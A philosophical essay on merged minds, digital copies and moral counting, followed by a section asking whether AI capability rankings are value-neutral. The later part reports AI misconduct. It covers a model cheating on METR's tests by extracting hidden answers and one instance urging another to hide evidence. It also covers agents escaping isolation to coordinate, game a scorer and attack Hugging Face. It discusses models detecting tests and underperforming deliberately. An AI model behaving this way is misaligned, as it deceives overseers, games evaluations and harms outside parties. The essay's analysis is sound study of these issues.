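The case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head, is the closest thing to a natural experiment. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most signals from the senses. The journalist Susan Dominus described them in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011, when they were four. Their family said that each could sometimes tell what the other was seeing or feeling. Tatiana, who didn't like ketchup, would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

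When the girls were two, a neurosurgeon covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light in the other's, and the visual part of the first girl's brain responded. He did not publish the results. Some neuroscientists doubted that the response showed she was seeing anything, because a signal can reach part of a brain without the person being aware of it.

Even if we accept everything the family reported, the twins did not have a single mind. They had different tastes and tempers, and they quarrelled. The ketchup story suggests two minds, since the same taste seems to have pleased one girl and disgusted the other. The case makes it more plausible that two people could share a sensation. But it is weak evidence about what would happen if a surgeon connected two adults, because the twins' brains had grown together from before birth.

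### Brains cut in two

Danaher and Petersen cite the philosopher Paul Churchland's suggestion that each of us may already depend on a link of this kind. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres. If the two halves can learn to work together this way, perhaps two people's brains could too.

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients after this operation. The left half of the brain usually controls speech, and each half receives visual information from the opposite side of a scene and controls the opposite hand. When the researchers briefly showed a patient the word "key" on the left, he would say he had seen nothing, but his left hand would pick out a key from a pile of objects. Sperry concluded that each patient had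 two separate streams of consciousness.

Not everyone agrees. Outside the laboratory, the patients mostly behaved like single people with a single set of plans. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that such patients may not have a whole number of minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and his colleagues reported on two patients who could say where a shape had appeared, and point to it with either hand, whichever side it was on. But they could not say whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided their perception but not their consciousness. Critics reply that the halves may still communicate through deeper parts of the brain, or by cues such as small eye movements. Very few patients are left to test, so the dispute may never end.

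Experts disagree about whether cutting 200 million fibres turns one mind into two, so they would probably also disagree about whether adding 200 million between two people had merged their minds. Nobody has merged two adults in this way, and none of this research shows that it is possible. BrainNet passed messages, the twins seem to share some sensations, and the patients had lost connections.

### The case for merging

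Danaher and Petersen start by asking us to consider that our moral views may be wrong, including our belief that individuals matter most. Moral views have changed a great deal since the late 1700s, when most European men accepted slavery and thought that women should have fewer rights than men. Many ancient societies put the family or the state first, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self at all. These examples are a good reason to listen to the argument for merging, but not much of a reason to accept it. Slavery ended and women gained rights largely because people took individuals more seriously, so those changes tend to support the view that Danaher and Petersen want us to question.

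Their positive case begins with intimacy. Even the closest lovers can only guess at each other's thoughts and feelings, and a shared mind would remove that barrier. Some people would reply that intimacy requires two people. Danaher and Petersen answer that members of a looser hivemind could keep some individuality, and that the wish to be close to someone, taken to its logical conclusion, is a wish to merge. But people can want something without wanting as much of it as possible, as they do with warmth. Part of the pleasure of being loved is that the love comes from someone else, which would be impossible after a complete merger.

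A second benefit is impartiality. People favour themselves, and Danaher and Petersen think that a hivemind which drew no distinctions between its members would achieve a perfected form of altruism. Its members would stop competing with one another. But a fully merged group that helped its members would only be looking after itself, just as I am not being generous when my left hand scratches my right. Whether it was good to outsiders would be a separate question. The Borg in Star Trek, for example, have no selfishness inside the collective but assimilate outsiders by force.

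Third, they argue that merging is compatible with a meaningful life. If meaning comes from pleasure, or from doing valuable things, a collective could have both. Robert Nozick thought that meaning comes from transcending our limits by connecting with something larger, and joining a hivemind comes close to that. A collective could also solve harder problems than any of us, and it might live for ever, as firms outlive their founders. The argument about solving harder problems is the strongest, because a cure for cancer is equally valuable whoever finds it. But scientific teams already pool their knowledge without merging, so we need evidence that merged teams would do much better.

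### Three objections and the replies

The first objection Danaher and Petersen consider is that we can't easily stop being individuals. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that each of us has one body and has to decide what to do with it, so we must act as a single agent whatever the truth about personal identity. Danaher and Petersen reply that some people manage with very little sense of self, such as the British philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he experiences his life as a series of short-lived selves. But Strawson's selves follow one another in the same body, and he presumably still feels only his own pain. Their better reply is that Korsgaard's argument depends on present technology. If several bodies could share one mind, they might have to act as a single agent for the same reason that one body does now.

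The second objection is that people have already tried to put the group before the individual, and that millions died under communist regimes as a result. Danaher and Petersen answer that communists wanted to end capitalism and make people equal, not to create a group mind, and that the technology for merging minds did not exist. A dictator who felt his prisoners' hunger would probably feed them, so the danger is greatest in a half-merged society, where some people could read or direct other people's minds without sharing their pain. Any gradual route to a hivemind would have to pass through a stage like this.

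Danaher and Petersen would not force anyone to merge, but the last objection is that perhaps nobody can validly agree to it, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. They reply that a slave remains an individual and loses his freedom, whereas members of a loose hivemind could be free to leave. Joining a complete hivemind would be more like choosing euthanasia, which many people think a person may do. That comparison fits badly with their suggestion that merging might be a way of escaping death. They do say that parts of the person would survive inside the hivemind, but parts of a person can survive when the person does not, as when a dead donor's organs are transplanted.

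They sensibly advise people to try a moderate merger before an irreversible one, but leaving even a moderate one might be hard. *When Two Become One* (2024), a paper on linking pairs of people, lists psychological domination and loss of mental privacy among the possible harms. If someone began to have doubts about the merger, the others would be aware of them and might be able to alter her thoughts directly.

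### Why separate persons matter

People who prefer to remain individuals can argue mainly from fairness, and need not think that the self is sacred. I can reasonably go to the dentist today to avoid toothache next month, because the person who suffers is the person who benefits. But if I suffer so that you can avoid toothache, I get no benefit in return. Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, ignores this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* also contrasts maximising well-being within one life with maximising it across several.

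Parfit thought his view of personal identity made the boundary between persons too shallow a fact to matter so much. Steuwer (2020) argues in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that this does not follow, even if Parfit is right about what matters in survival.

*Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses a similar reply by Tim Christie. In "Natural Separateness" (2009), Christie accepts that the boundary between persons may be shallow but denies that it is arbitrary, because each human being has a particular history, is a separate living organism, and can plan for the future. He argues that a morality for creatures like us has to respect these facts, and tries to prove it by imagining creatures for whom they are false.

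Christie's "mergers" are like us except that when two unattached mergers meet, they cannot help shaking hands, and their hands fuse for several years. Each keeps her own desires but feels whatever happens to the shared hand. Neither could promise to be in Leeds on Friday without asking the other. If one committed a theft, a judge could not send her to prison without also imprisoning the other, who is innocent. His second species has separate bodies but a single mind, in which every memory, pain and decision belongs to all. He finds it hard to imagine what morality would be like for them.

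Danaher doubts that this proves as much as Christie thinks, because conjoined twins already live rather like the mergers and have not needed a wholly new morality. He also suspects that the second case is confused, because if there is only one mind, nobody is sharing anything. That criticism of the description is fair, but it helps Christie's case. If there really were one mind, burning one of its hands to save another would be like accepting pain at the dentist for one's own benefit. The act is wrong among humans because a different person feels the burn. The boundary between persons can therefore make a great moral difference while it exists, even if it is shallow or removable.

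So the worst mistake would be to treat a broad hivemind as a narrow one. If only one mind were present, letting one body go hungry so that the others could eat might be no worse than dieting. But if the hungry member were still a separate person, it would be cruel, and she might be unable to object for herself.

### How many votes?

Voting normally assumes that we can count people. If a thousand neighbours merged completely into one mind, giving it one vote would mean that they lost political power by merging, but letting them keep their votes would give one mind a thousand. A partial merger would be even harder to handle, because unity comes in degrees and a person either has a vote or doesn't. The Hogan twins are an easier case because each has her own opinions, so each should have a vote, however many sensations they share.

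Copying creates the opposite problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software is quick and easy to duplicate, so digital minds could outnumber us in much less than a human lifetime. In a town of 10,000 voters, a digital candidate who made 10,001 copies of herself the night before an election could be sure of winning. Her copies would add almost no independent judgement, but judgement is not the only basis for equal votes, and each copy would have its own life to lead under the new government.

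The town could make all her copies share one vote. That seems fair when the copies are first made, but it would be unfair thirty years later, when one had become a nurse, another a landlord, and they no longer got along. The town could instead make new copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do. But if she and all her copies each made one new copy a year, there would be 262,144 of them after 18 years. The town could keep equal votes for everyone only by limiting how fast digital minds multiplied, and that would restrict a freedom humans expect to have for themselves.

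### Whose well-being?

Anna and Bea have linked their brains so that they share one headache, a single state that both of them feel. It is 5 units bad. Carl has a separate headache that is 7 units bad, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If we count the shared headache once, Carl should get the dose. If we count it twice, because two people are suffering, it adds up to 10 units and Anna and Bea should get the dose.

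In *Overlapping minds and the hedonic calculus* (2024), Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo discuss whether a headache shared by two people counts once or twice. They notice that our intuitions depend on how much else the two share. It seems right to count the headache twice if Anna and Bea have nothing else in common, but only once if they share almost every thought and feeling, because then there is hardly a second person for it to hurt. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that both intuitions could be correct if what matters for welfare is holistic, meaning that we can't value the headache apart from the rest of the mind it occurs in. When the headache spoils a concert for Anna and sleep for Bea, there are two different bad experiences, but there would be only one if they shared everything.

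This answer is plausible, and it avoids a very odd result. If we always counted a shared feeling once for each person who had it, we could link a million people to someone eating an ice cream and make it a million times as valuable. Together they would be a super-beneficiary of the kind Shulman and Bostrom describe, and they would need only one ice cream. On the holistic view, the gain would depend on how much the ice cream added to each person's different life. But the view doesn't provide a formula for cases in between, which would probably include most real mergers.

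Two copies of a mind running on separate computers have separate headaches, even if the headaches are exactly alike. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in the same state have two experiences. If he is right, curing both headaches would do twice as much good as curing one. The alternative is hard to accept, because it implies that torturing someone does no further harm if an exact copy of her is already suffering in the same way elsewhere.

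### Who is to blame?

We usually blame the person who decided to act, but in a linked group it may be unclear who that was. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, one person's intention moved another person's hand. If the hand had been holding a gun, we would blame the sender. Lyreskog and colleagues are more worried about future links that could give people new desires or intentions. If five people were connected to my brain and I found myself wanting to hurt my boss, perhaps none of us could tell where the wish had started.

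Groups raise a version of this problem even without technology. Suppose three directors must decide whether to sell a drug, and they reason as the three workers did about the electrical guard. Each director opposes the sale for a different reason, but the company's procedure approves it. If the drug kills people, every director can truthfully say that he was against selling it. It makes sense to hold the company responsible and make it pay. But the directors knew what the procedure could do and went along with it, so they should share the blame.

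Copying makes it hard to apply even the most basic rule of blame, that people are to blame only for what they did themselves. Suppose Victor robs a bank, then uploads his mind into two computers, which destroys his body. The copies are two different people, so they can't both be Victor, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other. If blame requires being the same person, neither is guilty, and anyone could escape prison by doing the same. It seems better to say that both inherit his guilt, because both remember planning the robbery and are pleased with how it went. That would mean two prison sentences for one robbery, though they would have to return the money only once. A copy made the week before the robbery is in a different position, because he has the same character as Victor but did not rob the bank.

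If Victor joined a narrow hivemind instead, locking up his old body would not confine him, and punishing the whole hivemind would punish everyone who had joined it in good faith. The hivemind might object that neither Victor nor those innocent people still exist, so there is nobody left to punish or spare. A court would have reason to be suspicious of this defence, because any criminal who could afford the operation could use it.

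## Is "more capable" a neutral term when it is said of an AI system?

Engineers who compare AI systems usually say that one is more capable than another, and seldom that it is wiser or kinder. Such a ranking depends on somebody's decisions about what to test and how to score it, even though "more capable" sounds like a plain report of test results. These comparisons therefore don't give us a way of ranking minds without deciding what is good.

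### From a test result to a ranking

Suppose a hospital wants a system that writes letters to patients who are going home. In a test, System A writes an accurate letter in 94 of 100 routine cases and 50 of 100 complicated ones, while System B does so in 88 and 80. These are descriptive claims, and anyone could check them by repeating the test under the same conditions.

Before the hospital can say which system is more capable, it has to decide how much weight to give routine and high-risk cases. If 95 per cent of its patients are routine cases, A will get about 92 per cent of all letters right and B about 88 per cent, but B will make far fewer mistakes about the patients who are most at risk. The hospital also has to decide whether a letter counts as a success if it is accurate but confuses the patient, whether to test A on its own or with access to the patient's records, and whether to test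 letters at all rather than, for example, how well the systems spot dangerous prescriptions.

These decisions depend on what the hospital cares about, but they don't make the ranking arbitrary. Once the hospital has stated them, which system did better is a matter of fact.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They object that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on how its designers weight puzzles, words and pictures, and that this reflects the designers' culture and values. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it as

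Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one whose program is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all these environments.

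Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because it was superb in one fairly complicated environment but useless in all others. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high either, compared with some learning programs, because our brains specialise in information from human senses. So a machine could score higher than us on this measure and still be worse than us at most of what we do.

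The formula gives simple environments more weight because an agent that knows nothing about its world does well to expect simple patterns. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, we say 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. This is a good reason to think that simple environments are more likely, but not that success in them matters more. The reasoning also assumes an agent that knows nothing, and we already know a great deal about the world we live in. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

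Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to compare rewards that arrive at different times. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid choosing a time limit or a discount rate, so they cap the total reward in every environment. The cap builds a preference about timing into each environment, so that choice is now made by choosing the environments.

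A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Imagine that there are only two environments, a coin-guessing game and a bus company that needs a timetable. In an ordinary language, the game might take 2 bits to describe and the bus company 6 (real programs would be much longer). In a language with a built-in command for bus companies, it could be the other way round. The table shows how this affects two agents:

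| | Reward in the coin game | Reward for the timetable | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.227 | 0.039 |
| Agent Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.141 | 0.258 |

The same agents are now in a different order. Legg and Hutter admit that this can happen, but expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if we choose a simple "reference machine", their term for what I have called the language. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the effect can be as large as possible. It describes a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where any departure from a chosen rule ends all further reward. An agent that follows the rule can then score close to the maximum, even if the rule is to press the same button for ever. Hutter's ideal agent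 AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose such a perverse machine in practice, so the result doesn't make every ranking worthless. But excluding perverse machines requires a principle for telling them from natural ones, and Leike and Hutter say that none is in sight.

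The formula is neutral about an agent's goals. If two environments are equally complex, and one rewards an agent for healing people while the other rewards it for poisoning them, equal success in either adds the same amount to its score. This fits Bostrom's idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal. A high score is therefore not evidence of good aims, which ought to worry anyone looking for a better being.

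### When cheating counts as success

Testers cannot run a system in every possible environment, so they use a limited set of tasks. They still have to decide what counts as completing one. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in June that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on this decision.

METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. The length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

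METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the problem. It caught Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
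|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the doubtful attempts isn't neutral. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves four honestly, fails two honestly, and cheats in the other four. Its success rate is 40 per cent if we count cheating as failure, 80 per cent if we count it as success, and 67 per cent if we discard the attempts in which it cheated. If it cheated because it couldn't solve those tasks, discarding them hides four failures. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

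METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a company that wants to know how much programming it can safely hand over. Transformer notes that under this rule Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A security officer might care more about the cheating, because a system that can find hidden source code in a test may be able to find it in her company's network. But the 270-hour figure would not measure that skill either. If a student steals the answers to a six-hour exam, we learn that he can steal but not whether he could have passed.

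METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so what looks like a property of the model may partly result from the test.

### The model and the software around it

A language model needs connecting software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness gives the model information about what has happened, passes on its moves, and determines how much of its earlier thinking it can still use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how much difference the harness made in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the aim without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a player needs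 compared with people.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model was set to do:

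| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8 per cent. That gap is still huge, so we can say that Astra is better than Sol at these games without deciding which harness is right.

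OpenAI had complained about the test in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its objection is reasonable, because its customers use the model with those settings switched on. ARC Prize's Standard harness is also reasonable, because it treats all companies alike. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

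The same problem affects the human side of the comparison. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. Both can be true, because the score penalises wasted moves and "humans can solve" a game if some people can, even if a typical person would give up. A machine that scores 60 per cent might therefore be ahead of the average person but behind people taken together.

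An enhanced person would raise similar questions. A woman with a memory implant might get top marks in an exam but fail if the examiners made her switch it off. It seems natural to test her with the implant on if it never leaves her head, but if she rents it by the hour, it seems more like a calculator. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction when it describes a further run as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In that run, Astra could write and execute its own programs, while the human testers had no such tools.

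ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### One agent or twelve hundred?

Even once the harness is settled, it can be unclear how many copies of a system to test. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to break into software. Each agent was a separate running copy, or instance, of one of several models. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they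 were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

The agent that started the message board passed its work to a newer agent with the same task, which sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents delegated parts of these assignments to still more agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as "a sprawling hierarchy".

It is imprecise to say that a model carried out the attack, because more than one model took part and most of the instances OpenAI launched did not. We can attribute some steps to a particular instance. One agent, for example, found working passwords for Hugging Face on the internet and posted them for the others. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked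 ruining their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

The group also had rules, such as which words to use to claim a job or veto someone else's, so it had a little of the rational unity of a firm or a court. The rules sometimes broke down and conflicts followed, and the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

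Axios writes that the agents "sacrificed their own". That is a fair description of persuading one instance to wreck its own task if each instance is an agent. If the group is the agent, it is more like a lizard shedding its tail. The difference matters morally only if an instance has interests of its own, and the incident doesn't show whether it does.

The number of copies of an AI system affects how dangerous it is, even if the copies never communicate. If one copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a network, and the chances are independent, 1,200 copies have about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. If they can communicate, the copy that succeeds can share its method with the rest. A tester who tried a single copy ten times would probably report that the model could not break into the network.

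### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Testing a group instead of a single agent can also reverse a ranking. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In one of its games, four players each decide whether to put their money into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone puts in £10, each gets £20 back. If one player keeps his £10 while the others pay in, he ends up with £25 and they get £15 each.

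OpenAI's GPT-4o paid into the pot in 96 of 100 trials, and its reasoning model o1 in only 20. Li and Shirado also tried a two-player game in which each player can cooperate or not, and repeated both games with models from three other companies. The figures are the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated:

| Without and with reasoning | Two-player game | Common pot |
|---|---|---|
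| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but barely for Claude, so reasoning does not have to make a model selfish. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation fell to 33 per cent when it used 15 steps. In their example, though, the last of five steps was to "ensure self-interest", which is unlikely to have encouraged generosity. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, so the example may show where the selfishness came from.

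When groups of four played ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. Yet in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions it did not match. So o1 is the better choice for someone who wants a model to play on her behalf against generous opponents, but GPT-4o is the better choice if everybody will use the same model.

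Proto and his colleagues found the reverse in people: more intelligent groups learned to cooperate. The difference may come from the set-up. Proto's players knew how likely another round was and practised over many games, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

Companies have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, and the agents in the ExploitGym test behaved very differently. Over 90 per cent of those already active on the message board soon joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers", even though the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. This was not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates that cooperation can be bad for outsiders, since Hugging Face would have been better off if the agents had been more selfish.

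### Critics of "intelligence" and "AGI"

If rankings of AI systems depend so much on what people want from them, words like "intelligence" may hide the choice of what to value. The philosopher Stephen Cave argued in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that the word has long been used to justify some people's rule over others. Men claimed to be more intelligent than women, and colonisers than the people they colonised. Cave thinks this history still affects how people think about AI, because people used to linking intelligence with dominance will expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them.

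This may explain why "more intelligent" so easily suggests "superior", but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. A machine with the means and a motive to take control would be dangerous whatever our ancestors believed about intelligence.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work). They argue that "intelligence", like "health", carries assumptions about which abilities are desirable, and that researchers are wrong to present such a goal as purely technical. OpenAI's definition refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Under this definition, comforting a dying parent counts only if somebody would otherwise pay a nurse to do it. The paper also cites a report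 that OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft to treat AGI as achieved only when its systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits. A system could therefore pass this profit test without meeting OpenAI's definition, or the reverse.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has been cited as an example of false neutrality. The criticism is only partly fair, since Legg and Hutter discuss how values affect ordinary tests and admit that their own rankings depend on the reference machine. But they also call the measure "objective" and say that it involves no subjective criteria, which is hard to reconcile with that admission.

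Blili-Hamelin and her co-authors want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more kinds of people help choose them. They base their case for variety partly on Hong and Page's work on diverse groups, which is weaker evidence than they suggest, given Thompson's criticism of it. They concede that they cannot rule out the reply that AGI needs only a better definition, such as a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars. But they answer that people often favour AGI because they want a single vision to unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They add that the hype around the word makes it harder to tell what AI can really do.

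Their advice to be specific is good. "Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness" is much more informative than "Astra is close to AGI". Their case for giving up AGI as a goal is weaker. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal has the advantage of being clearly non-technical, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence.

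### Capability as a hazard

People who work on AI safety can reply that they don't use "capable" as a compliment. They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its alignment, which is roughly whether it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. A virologist who says that a new strain spreads more easily is not praising it. OpenAI sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and METR's report on Sol considers whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for improving AI systems without human help. METR concluded that it had not, and meant this to be reassuring.

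This is a good answer to the charge that people who call a system "more capable" are assuming that more is better. But the term still isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to measure. A government might worry most about biological weapons, and a trade union about software that can do its members' jobs. "Aligned" doesn't mean "good" either, since a system that faithfully carried out a tyrant's wishes would be aligned with the tyrant.

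Capability and alignment are also hard to separate in a test, because what a system does depends on both. Sol's cheating lowered its score under METR's usual rule, although some of the cheating required considerable skill. A system that deliberately did badly would look less capable than it was.

METR concentrated on capability because it thinks what current models can do is the main limit on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve, and alignment may also become harder to measure. OpenAI reports that in a new test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when run without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is the company's test of its own product, and it covers one kind of misconduct.

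If the result is right, Astra is more capable than Sol and also better behaved, at least in that situation. But METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. It had found that Sol often reasoned about being tested, and OpenAI had told it of cases in which Sol tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misconduct. A model that never misbehaves in a test may have better aims or be better at recognising tests. Nothing suggests that Astra was hiding anything, but we could not have learned from a perfect score whether it was. METR thinks that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.
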